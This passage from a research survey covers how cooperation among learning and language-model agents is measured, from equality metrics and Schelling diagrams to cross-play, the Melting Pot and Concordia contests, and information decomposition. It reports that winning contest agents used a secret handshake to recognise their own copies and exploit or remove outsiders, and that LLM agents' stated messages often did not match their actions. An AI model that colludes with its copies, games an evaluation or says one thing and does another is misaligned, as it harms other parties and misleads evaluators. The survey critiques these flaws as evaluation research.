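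Equal returns are not always the right target either. Mohamed and colleagues also ran Cleanup with two agents that valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. All five agents ate about the same number of apples, so those two got about twice the return. If the returns were 200, 200, 100, 100 and 100, equality would be 0.83, even though the agents had eaten equal shares of the apples. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) handles such differences by requiring that, on each agent's own payoffs, mutual cooperation is better than both mutual defection and being exploited.

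### Schelling diagrams

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows the incentives behind the outcomes measured so far. It plots what an agent earns against ℓ, the number of other agents that cooperate. One curve is for an agent that cooperates too, R_c(ℓ + 1), and the other is for an agent that defects, R_d(ℓ).

Take a public goods game in which four players have 1 coin each. They can keep it or pay it into a fund, which is doubled and shared equally among all four. A contributor gets 2(ℓ + 1)/4, and a player who keeps the coin gets 1 + 2ℓ/4:

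| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The curve for keeping the coin is always 0.5 higher than the curve for contributing it, so a selfish player never contributes, although all four would get 2 instead of 1 if everyone did. In Stag Hunt the curves cross, because cooperating gives a higher reward only if the other player also cooperates.

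In a grid game, the diagram depends on which behaviour counts as cooperating. Leibo and colleagues set two thresholds on a measure such as aggressiveness and left out the policies in between. Perolat and colleagues drew their diagram by comparing agents that used the beam with agents that did not. Late in training, an agent got more reward by using the beam, whatever the others did, so all twelve would use it in equilibrium. The group's reward was highest when seven agents did not use it.

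### How selfish agents can afford to be

Two games can both be social dilemmas although one is much harder to resolve. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measure this by having agents share their rewards. Each agent keeps a fraction s of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the others:

Rᵢ′ = s·Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ Rⱼ, summed over the other agents j.

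The self-interest level s* is the largest share s of their own rewards that agents can keep while every agent still prefers to cooperate. In the public goods game above, contributing costs a player 0.5 and gives each of the other three 0.5. After sharing, the net effect on the contributor is −0.5s + 0.5(1 − s), which is positive if s is below 0.5, so agents can keep up to half of their rewards. The lowest possible value of s* is 1/n for n agents, where they in effect have a common reward.

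Nobody can calculate s* by hand for Cleanup or Harvest, so Willis and colleagues estimated it with seven PPO agents. They first trained selfish agents, then lowered s in steps and continued training. Their estimate is the largest s at which the group's reward was not statistically worse than the best they found. In Harvest, the results near the threshold were:

| Fraction each agent keeps | Value of own apple relative to another agent's | Group reward |
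|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 to 1 | 208 |
| 0.33 | 3 to 1 | 295 |
| 0.29 | 5 to 2 | 540 |
| 0.25 | 2 to 1 | 510 |

This puts s* for Harvest between 0.29 and 0.33. For Cleanup it is between 0.25 and 0.29, so an agent has to value another's apple at about half of its own. (SocialJax agents with that weighting also cooperated in Cleanup.)

The estimate depends on the learning algorithm as well as the game. Agents that had trained alone, and so had not learned to act selfishly toward others, also learned to cooperate at an s slightly above s*.

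A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma. Agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and mushrooms that reward everyone, and agents trained from scratch mostly ate the selfish kind. Sharing rewards did not help, and the Schelling diagram showed that even a selfish agent generally earned more reward by cooperating, because eating a shared mushroom makes more of them grow. The agents did poorly because they failed to learn this, not because their interests conflicted.

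### Social value orientation

Psychologists describe how much a person cares about others' outcomes with an angle called social value orientation. In the simplest version, which Mohamed and colleagues use, an agent with angle φ values an outcome at

cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (average reward of the others).

At 0° only the agent's own reward counts, at 45° its own reward and the others' rewards count equally, and at 90° only the others' rewards count. Keeping a quarter of its own reward, as in Cleanup above, corresponds to an angle of about 72°.

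McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use the angle as a target instead. They calculate an agent's observed angle, θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward), and reduce its reward in proportion to the gap between θ and its target angle. In the group that earns 30, 30, 0 and 0, each high earner has an observed angle of 18° and each low earner 90°. An agent that earned nothing because it was bad at finding apples would also have an angle of 90°, so the observed angle measures how the reward was distributed, not the agent's preferences.

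They trained populations of 30 agents and drew groups of five from them for each episode. The average results were:

| Target angles in the population | Harvest variant: group reward | Equality | Cleanup: group reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

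Populations of only altruists earned a lot but shared it unequally. Most of their agents did the work, while a few specialised in eating the apples. The mixed populations did much better in Cleanup. They needed a high average angle, which fits the estimate of about 72°, although the two studies changed the rewards in different ways.

### Little agreement on measures

In their 2023 review, Du and colleagues found that nearly all mixed-motive studies report the group's total reward, and some also report sustainability and equality. They found little consensus on how else to measure cooperativeness, with most papers introducing measures that fit only their own game or method. For Cleanup, these include each agent's contribution to cleaning, turn-taking and territoriality, and for the Coin Game, the share of coins in the agent's own colour. Papers about gifts between agents report the number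 of gifts, which shows that agents used the mechanism but not that anyone was better off.

According to the review, more general measures are needed. One candidate comes from a method it describes, in which some agents imitate how "nice" others are to them. The niceness of another agent's action is Q(s, a) − V(s), the affected agent's expected future reward given the action minus what it expected in that situation. Because niceness is in units of reward, it applies to any game, but it relies on a network's estimates of future reward, which may be wrong. In 2025, Guo and colleagues again designed their own measures of cooperative and competitive behaviour for SocialJax.

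### Cooperation from altered rewards

Even if researchers agreed on the measures, high scores for efficiency, equality and sustainability wouldn't show that agents understand each other, because changing their rewards can produce all three.

The inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues are a clear case. Each agent learns from

Uᵢ = Rᵢ − α/(N − 1)·Σ max(Rⱼ − Rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1)·Σ max(Rᵢ − Rⱼ, 0),

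where α is its dislike of earning less than others (envy) and β is its dislike of earning more (guilt). In the games, fading sums of recent rewards take the place of the totals, and every agent can see everyone's sums. The researchers got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

With these values, an agent that earned 0 in the group of 30, 30, 0 and 0 scores −100. Firing its beam at one of the high earners takes 1 from itself and 50 from the target, and raises its score to about −55. It therefore has a strong reason to punish whoever is ahead, even without knowing that agent's intentions. In Harvest, one such agent out of five was enough to make the group harvest sustainably, although the fines removed much of the group's reward. In Cleanup, guilt produced cooperation but envy did not, because fining an agent does not make cleaning more attractive to it.

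When the researchers delayed these penalties, the benefit disappeared. This suggests the penalties worked mainly by giving each agent an immediate signal of harm that would otherwise show up much later. Hughes and colleagues present not having to model the other agents' behaviour as an advantage of their method.

Their agents still needed to see each other's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues removed that requirement too. During training, each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies this model to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place, and uses the estimates in a social term like Hughes and colleagues'. The agents send no messages, and each acts using only its own observation.

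One test, Escape Room, has five agents. An agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever, and if at least three pull it in the same step, every agent at the door gets 10 points. The best possible total is 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever, while the best of the new agents reached 17. In Cleanup, the new agents produced about as much as agents that saw the true rewards. In Harvest, they got twice the return of the selfish agents but less than the best agents that saw the true rewards.

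These agents do model others in a limited sense, because during training each one estimates how well the others are doing. The estimate covers only the others' rewards, not their beliefs or plans, and isn't used directly to choose actions. This makes such agents a good control when a paper credits cooperation to a communication channel or a partner model. Agents with the same network and a reward that gives some weight to others, but no channel or partner model, show how much cooperation the reward alone can produce.

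### Swapping in a fixed partner

An agent that helps because its reward includes others' rewards may help any partner, while a reciprocating agent helps only partners that help it. The two can look the same when everyone cooperates, so researchers have to test the agent with different partners. They pair it with a program that always cooperates, then with one that always defects, and compare how often it cooperates with each. An unconditional helper cooperates equally often with both, but a reciprocator stops cooperating with the defector.

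Comparing rewards instead would give the wrong answer. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 4 and 0 otherwise), 100 rounds give the agent under test the following totals:

| Agent under test | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Always defects | 400 | 100 | 103 |
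| Plays tit-for-tat | 300 | 99 | 300 |

The agent that always defects earns the most against both fixed partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, notes the same about its repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The suite therefore also includes partners that reciprocate, against which always defecting does badly. One such partner cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects for good.

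Other partners test whether an agent keeps adjusting. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) includes one that cooperates for three interactions and then defects for the rest of the episode, which would reveal whether an agent relies on its first impression. Another starts by defecting and switches to tit-for-tat once the agent defects against it, so an agent that always cooperates never gets it to cooperate.

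The probe is easiest when information about the partner reaches the agent through a single input. In Orzan, Acar and colleagues' *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024), pairs of agents play public goods games, and each agent's policy can depend on whether its partner's reputation is good or bad. The researchers chose a rule that gives a good reputation to agents that cooperate with partners who have a good reputation and defect against those who have a bad one. Separately, they tried adding a reward equal to what the agent would earn by playing against itself. Reputation and the added reward both raised cooperation, but only reputation depends on who the partner is. Switching the partner's reputation from good to bad, with everything else the same, would show whether a given agent responds to it.

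In Cleanup, it is harder to tell whether an agent is responding to its partner, because a partner that never cleans also leaves the river dirtier, and the agent may clean more or less because of the dirt. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping pollution at the same level whichever partner is present. They also need to test the agent with several partners at once, since one defector among four cooperators may have little effect on its behavior.

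There is some evidence that altered rewards produce unconditional help. McKee and colleagues report that in populations where all agents share rewards in the same way, some agents take on the prosocial work and keep doing it no matter how much the group changes. Hughes and colleagues call their guilt-averse agents quite exploitable, because these agents cooperated only when the whole group was guilt-averse.

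However, an agent can reciprocate without understanding its partner, since tit-for-tat needs to remember only its partner's last move. An inequity-averse agent might also treat a cooperator and a defector differently only because it sees that one earns more. Hiding the rewards during the test would rule that out, and the memory-copying test described earlier would show whether the agent had stored anything about its partner.

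## Testing agents with partners they have not met

Most of the scores described so far come from agents playing with their training partners. These agents can do well by relying on conventions that other agents don't share. For example, two pairs of agents can learn opposite codes for the same two symbols. Their reward doesn't show whether their cooperation would work with almost anyone or only within the group.

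### Private conventions

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to demonstrate the problem. Two players each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine, say lever 3, and score 1 every time. Another pair may settle on lever 7. Nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so two separately trained agents will match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Two strangers should both pull the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, but agents that train together to get the highest score never choose it.

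Training an agent with copies of itself is called self-play. Researchers use cross-play to test whether self-play has produced private conventions. They run the same training several times from different random starting points, then pair an agent from one run with an agent from another. If the original pairs score much higher than the mixed pairs, the agents depend on conventions particular to their run.

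Hu and colleagues used cross-play to test agents in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players can see their partners' cards but not their own, and they give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. The best possible score is 25. Since hints are scarce, good teams give them extra meanings by convention. The researchers trained twelve agents with each of four methods, all based on a standard learning algorithm for the game:

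| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra task of predicting which of its own cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods have nearly the same self-play scores. But agents trained separately with the standard algorithm could hardly play with each other. One agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

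Hu and colleagues' remedy is Other-Play, which shuffles the names of the colours separately for each agent in each training episode, so that conventions tied to a particular colour stop working. Self-play maximises the joint score J(π¹, π²), whereas Other-Play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all relabellings φ that leave the rules of the game unchanged. In the lever game, shuffling prevents the agents from agreeing on one of the nine equal levers, so they learn to pull the one with a reward of 0.9. Some private codes still work after shuffling. For example, one agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

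The researchers also had 20 members of a board game club play with two of the agents. The players scored 15.75 on average with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with one trained by ordinary self-play.

### What cross-play misses

If agents from separate runs of one method can't cooperate with each other, they are unlikely to cooperate with anyone else. Agents that can may still fail with other partners, because agents from different runs have the same learning algorithm and often the same kind of network. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and only 12.18 with Clone Bots, which imitate human players.

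Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, provide a clearer case. They tested several learning methods in two-player Hanabi with two kinds of outside partner. One was a pair of bots trained on records of human games, and the other was a bot programmed to follow a set of conventions that human players use:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows human conventions |
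|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, each agent learning separately | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| The same, with a large bonus for varied actions | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |

With the bonus for varied actions, agents from different training runs played together almost perfectly, but they did no better than before when paired with the bots trained on human games. Chirra and colleagues therefore call a high cross-play score necessary but not sufficient evidence that agents can coordinate with strangers.

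Researchers have made the test harder in several ways. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) varies the implementation details of a method, as would happen if different teams wrote the code. For Other-Play, it found that ordinary cross-play was a reasonable substitute for this more thorough test. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) pairs each agent with 40 others, trained by four methods that were not designed for playing with strangers. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) uses partners trained by rival methods, and also people, who play in real time and then rate how fluent the collaboration felt.

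All of these games are fully cooperative, so the only risk with an unfamiliar partner is a misunderstanding. In a mixed-motive game, the partner may also exploit the agent, or stop cooperating because the agent exploited it. A test for such games needs partners that behave in both of these ways.

### Melting Pot

The Melting Pot test suite was designed to test agents with partners they have not met. It separates the physical game, called the substrate, from the agents that play in it. The substrate consists of the map, the objects and the rules. The agents under test, called the focal population, can train on the substrate for any length of time. The background population consists of fixed agents that the focal agents never meet in training. A scenario specifies a substrate, a background population and the number of agents to draw from each population.

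Focal agents are called residents when they are in the majority and visitors when they are in the minority. In Cleanup with seven players, a resident scenario might put six focal agents with one free-rider, to test whether their cooperation survives. A visitor scenario might put one focal agent among six others that take turns cleaning, to test whether it notices and joins in. An agent needs to do well in both roles because its designers don't know in advance how many copies of it there will be.

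*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the designers make the background agents. They decide what an agent should do, train it with special rewards for doing that, and often use a short script to switch it between several trained behaviours. One such agent cleans the river only when others are cleaning. The background agents' social behaviour is therefore largely scripted, which is useful in a test because the researchers know what the partners are doing and why.

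The score is the average return of the m focal agents,

R̄ = (1/m) · Σ Rᵢ, summed over the focal agents only.

Since a good return in one game may be a poor one in another, the organisers rescale it:

normalised score = (R̄ − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline).

If the worst baseline earns 20 and the best 120, a population that earns 95 scores 0.75, and one that earns 145 scores 1.25. A score above 1 means the population beat the best baseline. The score excludes the background agents' returns, an omission that turned out to matter a good deal.

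### The 2023 contest

In 2023, Trivedi and colleagues ran a contest with four of Melting Pot's games:

| Game | Players | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 7 | Clean a river so that apples grow, or eat the apples |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Collect items that stand for cooperating or defecting, then meet other players and receive payoffs based on what they carry |
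| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Plant and eat berries, which ripen faster if most are the same colour, although players prefer different colours |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Claim walls for reward, break through them, and remove other players for good |

Teams could study 22 public scenarios while developing their agents. The final ranking used 51 held-out scenarios, each run for 80 episodes. For ten days, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 and could change their agents in response, so the tests were not entirely blind. Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1.

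The top entry, from the team Marlshmallows, used a separate set of handwritten rules for each game instead of learning. The team improved the rules by watching where they failed.

In Territory: Rooms, the rules include a secret handshake. Every agent starts the game by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence, and it treats any neighbour that doesn't do the same as an outsider from the background population. Agents that come into view of each other later must also fire the beam once as a greeting. There are only eight other players to greet, so any agent that fires it more than eight times must be an outsider. The agents claim walls from outsiders and attack any outsiders they can reach.

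In Cleanup, the agents walk to the west wall and line up side by side. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners, and the others on the wall eat apples for the rest of the episode. A cleaner leaves to eat if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps or has seen enough other players in the river. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, the agents prefer to collect the items that stand for defecting.

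In this Cleanup game, the programmers hand-coded the agents to recognise members of their group, divide the work and adjust to what others are doing. Researchers would like agents to learn these behaviours, which someone watching a video of the game might describe without knowing that they were programmed.

### Why the handshake paid

The handshake is a private convention of the kind that cross-play exposes, yet it helped to win a contest about cooperating with strangers, because the focal agents all come from the same team and several of them usually play together. In resident scenarios, they are the majority. An agent that recognises its own copies can cooperate with them and exploit everyone else.

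Focal agents can raise their score by driving out the background agents, even when this lowers the group's total reward. For example, if six focal agents and three background agents cooperate, each could earn 50, for a total of 450. If the focal agents instead drive out the other three and earn 60 each, the total falls to 360, but their score rises from 50 to 60.

Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background agents with low returns. The problem was worst among the hand-written entries, but others had a similar aim. One team that trained its agents by reinforcement learning wrote that the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma game would be to cooperate with its own agents and defect against the rest, but found the two groups hard to tell apart. In one recorded episode of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents removed the only background agent and then shared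 the space.

Averaging over games also hid uneven performance. The top two teams placed highest because they did extremely well in a few games, despite doing badly in others. In hindsight, the organisers would have ranked teams on each game separately and used several measures of social welfare. They also propose reporting the background agents' rewards to indicate how trained agents might affect people around them.

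Drawing the focal agents in a scenario from several different teams would remove the benefit of a handshake more directly.

### Abilities instead of a single score

A single average can't show why an entry did well. Trivedi and colleagues had labelled each of the 51 scenarios to show which of 16 social demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, it makes on an agent. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used these labels to estimate a profile of abilities for each entry, with a type of statistical model called a measurement layout.

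The researchers first shortened the list of demands. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism applied to exactly the same scenarios, as did teaching and sanctioning, so they kept one demand from each group. They also dropped every demand associated with higher scores, since a demand is supposed to make a task harder. That left seven: reciprocity, convention following, forgiveness, teaching, time pressure, being a visitor, and dealing with prosocial newcomers.

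The model gives each entry one ability θⱼ for each demand j, and one base rate ρ, all between 0 and 1. In scenario i, each of the seven demands contributes a factor:

λᵢⱼ = θⱼ if demand j is present, and λᵢⱼ = ρ if it is absent.

The expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the product of all seven factors, Λᵢ = λᵢ₁ · λᵢ₂ · … · λᵢ₇. Multiplying them means a strong ability can't make up for a weak one. Actual scores vary around Λᵢ.

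Take an entry with a base rate of 0.9 in a scenario with two demands, for which its abilities are 0.5 and 0.6. The five absent demands contribute 0.9 each, so the expected score is

0.9⁵ × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.59 × 0.3 ≈ 0.18.

The base rate in Tešić and colleagues' formula is better understood as a factor that applies once for every missing demand than as the chance of success when no demand is present, which is how they describe it. When no demand is present, the formula gives an expected score of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Small differences in the base rate therefore compound.

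The model estimates abilities from the scores. It starts by assuming that every value of an ability is equally likely and that the base rate is probably high. The scores then make some values much more likely than others. Each entry had 816 data points, except weaker entries, which had 204. Each data point was an average over five episodes. The researchers used four fifths of the data to fit the model and the rest to check its predictions.

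### What the profiles found

Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base rates, so much of their lead came from scenarios, or parts of scenarios, that required no particular social skill. Several learned entries also had high base rates, so these were not limited to entries with hand-written rules. Some lower-scoring entries had more reciprocity and convention following than some higher-scoring ones.

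The published estimates for two entries show how this happens. One is from the winning team and the other from the team listed as Team 5. The last two rows follow from the formula:

| | Winning team | Team 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.837 | 0.803 |
| Ability as a visitor | 0.974 | 0.635 |
| Convention following | 0.570 | 0.678 |
| Reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.705 |
| Expected score with no demands | 0.29 | 0.22 |
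| Expected score if the scenario requires convention following and reciprocity | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The winner is ahead in scenarios that require no social ability but behind in those that require both of these abilities. It could still win overall because the contest averaged results across all the scenarios.

Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading entries may have exploited a weakness of the contest by specialising in situations where cooperation brought no advantage. This fits what Trivedi and colleagues saw in the videos, but the profiles alone are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear to be.

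The model uses only an entry's own returns, so a high "reciprocity" means that the entry earned a lot in scenarios labelled with reciprocity, whether or not its agents returned favours. The winner's ability as a visitor is almost perfect, and higher than its base rate, so according to the model the winner did better when strangers outnumbered it. An agent that exploits a generous host population would get the same result as one that fits in with it.

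The labels are also crude. Each scenario is marked as either requiring forgiveness or not, and only a few require it. Entries hardly differed in estimated forgiveness, teaching or ability to handle time pressure, perhaps because they were equally good or because there was too little data to separate them.

I worry more about the demands that the researchers dropped. A demand might go with higher scores because most entries had the relevant ability, or because it occurred in an easy game. Using the scores to decide which demands to keep, and then using those demands to explain the scores, makes the remaining ones more likely to look like real difficulties. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the dropped demands may reflect important abilities too. They also left out the effect of the game itself, so low "reciprocity" could partly reflect trouble with one map.

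The model predicted some entries' scores poorly, and the researchers discuss profiles only for entries where it explained more than a quarter of the variation in the held-out data (R² above 0.25). Their comparison of strong and weak entries therefore leaves out some of the field, although their full list of estimates, the source of the table above, covers every entry.

### Language models among strangers

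*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to the Melting Pot contest, which used language models and was held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which agents say in ordinary language what they want to do, and a language model called the Game Master decides what happens. The contest kept Melting Pot's focal and background populations and its resident and visitor roles.

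There were five games:

- Haggling: merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- Pub Coordination: friends with different tastes try to end up in the same pub, which may turn out to be closed.
- Labor Collective Action: workers decide each day whether to strike, which helps everyone if enough of them do it, or to earn their wages.
- State Formation: the elders of two villages negotiate a defence against raiders and have to win over their own people.
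- Reality Show: contestants talk and then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt.

All entries used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the code around it, which decides what the model remembers and what questions it answers before it acts. Differences between entries therefore came from this code, not from teams' budgets. The organisers tested the final agents of 25 teams in 14 held-out scenarios.

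The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline the organisers called the rational agent.

After this round, the five leading entries and the baseline played against each other. This is the cross-play between different teams that the 2023 contest lacked. Elo is a rating system from chess, and a higher number is better:

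| Entry | Approach, as its team described it | Elo in the first round | Elo in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | Chooses among several "expert" personalities | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | Infers how the world and the other agents work, then asks for advice | 1577 | 1538 |
| Super Agent | Considers each agent's persona and mental state, and avoids risk | 1566 | 1476 |
| cgcal | Looks for common ground while keeping track of its own profit | 1564 | 1561 |
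| Loss-aversion agent | Rates the likely loss from each action and picks the smallest | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent | Baseline | 1477 | 1459 |

The leader of the first round came last in the final, behind the baseline. The five had similar first-round ratings, so some reordering was to be expected, but a drop below the baseline is hard to explain by that alone. In this mixed-motive setting, doing well with the organisers' partners did not guarantee doing well with other teams' agents, much as a good self-play score can disappear in cross-play.

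Explicit models of other agents brought no obvious advantage. Super Agent reasoned about the others' mental states and finished behind the loss-aversion agent, whose description mentions only its own losses. The entries differed in many other ways, though, so this is weak evidence at best. Two teams again tried to recognise their own copies, one to cooperate with them and the other to detect groups of colluding agents. They finished 20th and 23rd in the first round.

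### Persuasion and norm enforcement

Before the contest began, Smith and colleagues had also labelled the games with the abilities they require. A requirement for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour (getting others to keep to a norm) was in each case associated with a score 10 to 20 percentage points lower for the average agent. Ability profiles made with the same kind of model were consistent with this. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the baseline, and the weakest agents were notably poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

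Both would matter a lot in a strike, where a worker has to talk colleagues into joining and then deal with those who go back to work.

But there are only five games, and the labels overlap with them almost completely. Every game except Haggling is labelled as requiring persuasion, only Reality Show as requiring convention following, and only Pub Coordination as requiring coordination. A statistical analysis can therefore hardly separate the effect of lacking persuasion from the effect of Haggling being easier, or of its theoretical maximum being easier to approach.

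A separate language model reviewed the logs and flagged agents that stopped pursuing their goals, acted selfishly, or departed from the behavior their code was meant to produce. Teams also reported that their agents' messages often did not match their actions, as Yao and colleagues also found in their bargaining games. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher during development, so some of the low scores reflect overfitting to the public scenarios.

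The most important limit is the model, Gemma 2 9B, which was a small model for 2024 and sometimes produced output unrelated to the scenario. The average of 0.426 is therefore weak evidence of what agents built on current models could do.

### Programs written for strangers

Chirra and colleagues show how much the language model can matter, at least when all players share a goal. In a study reported in November 2026, they asked language models to write programs that play cooperative games with partners they have never met. Each model received the rules and had two hours to write a program, run it with copies of itself and revise it. Every run started afresh with a differently worded prompt and no access to the other runs. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

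In Overcooked V2, a harder version of the cooking game, some kitchens force the cooks to agree on a convention while they play. In one of these, agents trained by self-play scored 194 with their own partners and −30 in cross-play. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 with their own partners and 218 in cross-play. In the card game Yokai, with nine cards and imperfect memory, its programs scored 6.9 in cross-play, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people in a small earlier test.

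Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together, and the best mixed pair was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Weaker models wrote less compatible programs. An earlier study, from 2026, found that older language models failed at even simple coordination with strangers, so models' ability to coordinate has improved quickly.

Hanabi was the exception. Fable's programs scored 19.50 in cross-play, well below the 24.43 of the best learning method. But with the bot that follows human conventions, they scored 14.87 and that method scored 4.41. When the researchers gave the model a written description of the conventions, the programs' score with the bot rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself.

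Some of this compatibility came from the instructions. When the researchers told the models to maximise self-play scores instead, the gap between self-play and cross-play widened, and was larger for the more capable models. So a strong model can write or avoid a private convention, depending on its instructions.

Some of this cooperation may also come from training data. Models that have learned from much the same human text may agree on the obvious way to run a kitchen. Chirra and colleagues tested a narrower possibility, that the models had memorised the games. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six original kitchens, yet its programs beat every earlier method in them, and the models also did well in two kitchens that the researchers had just designed. These results make memorisation an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how much the shared training data helped.

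A program can be read, unlike a trained network. Chirra and colleagues found code that predicts the partner's responses, signals a convention, detects when the partner departs from it and then switches to another. This code clearly contains and uses a partner model, although a language model wrote it in response to a prompt.

None of these partners had anything to gain by exploiting the program, so the results can't be applied to Melting Pot's games. The mixed team in OpenSocialJax, where Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while others cleaned less, comes closer to testing an agent with partners that can exploit it. Swapping in fixed partners, as described earlier, would show whether that model cooperates with any partner or only with those that cooperate in return.

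## Measuring whether a group does more than its members separately

Influence scores, probes and partner swaps each test one agent or one pair. Some claims are about the whole group, for example that its members coordinate in a way that can't be detected by watching each one separately. To test such claims, researchers have begun to measure synergy, the information about an outcome that is available only from several sources together.

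### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a method that they named partial information decomposition. It splits up the mutual information between several sources and one outcome. Suppose two agents take actions X₁ and X₂, and Y is an outcome, such as whether apples grow. The information that the two actions provide about Y has four parts. Each action may provide unique information that the other lacks (Un₁ and Un₂), both may provide the same, redundant information (Red), and some may come only from the combination, which is the synergy (Syn):

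I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Anyone with enough data can estimate the three quantities on the left, but three equations can't determine four unknowns. Researchers therefore add a rule for one of the parts. A common one sets redundancy to the smaller of the two separate contributions:

Red = min{ I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) }.

Substituting this gives Syn = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − max{ I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) }.

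Two cases with fair bits show the extremes. In the first, each agent flips a coin to decide whether to clean the river, and apples grow only if exactly one of them cleans (the exclusive-or of their choices). One agent's choice alone provides no information about whether apples will grow, since the chance remains one half, but the two choices together determine it. In the second, the river is dirty half the time, and both agents see its state and clean exactly when it is dirty. Here Y is the state of the river, which both agents copy.

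| Case | I(X₁; Y) | I(X₂; Y) | I(X₁, X₂; Y) | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one agent must clean | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Both agents copy the river | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

Earlier researchers often used synergy minus redundancy, which follows from the three equations alone. It is +1 in the first row and −1 in the second, but it is 0 both for a group with one bit each of synergy and redundancy and for a group with neither.

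High synergy is not the same as good teamwork. The coin-flipping agents do not coordinate and get apples only half the time, yet they have one bit of synergy because of the rules of the game. If they learn to divide the work, so that one always cleans and the other never does, apples grow every time. The outcome then no longer varies, so nothing can provide information about it, and all four parts are 0.

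### Rules that disagree

The minimum rule treats two sources as redundant if they provide the same amount of information, even when the information is about different things. Suppose two agents each flip a coin and Y lists both results. Each agent provides one bit about its own flip, so the natural answer is one unique bit each, but the minimum rule gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. Williams and Beer's rule, which takes the minimum separately for each possible outcome of Y and then averages, gives the same result. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that their rule does not fully capture redundancy.

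Researchers have since proposed many alternatives. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, analysed one that rests on how useful each source is for making decisions. *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure* (2020) defines synergy as the information that somebody could publish without revealing the state of any single source. These are the bits of synergy that each approach gives for two coin-flipping agents:

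| Outcome | Minimum rule | Decision-based measure | Disclosure measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples grow if exactly one agent cleans | 1 | 1 | 1 |
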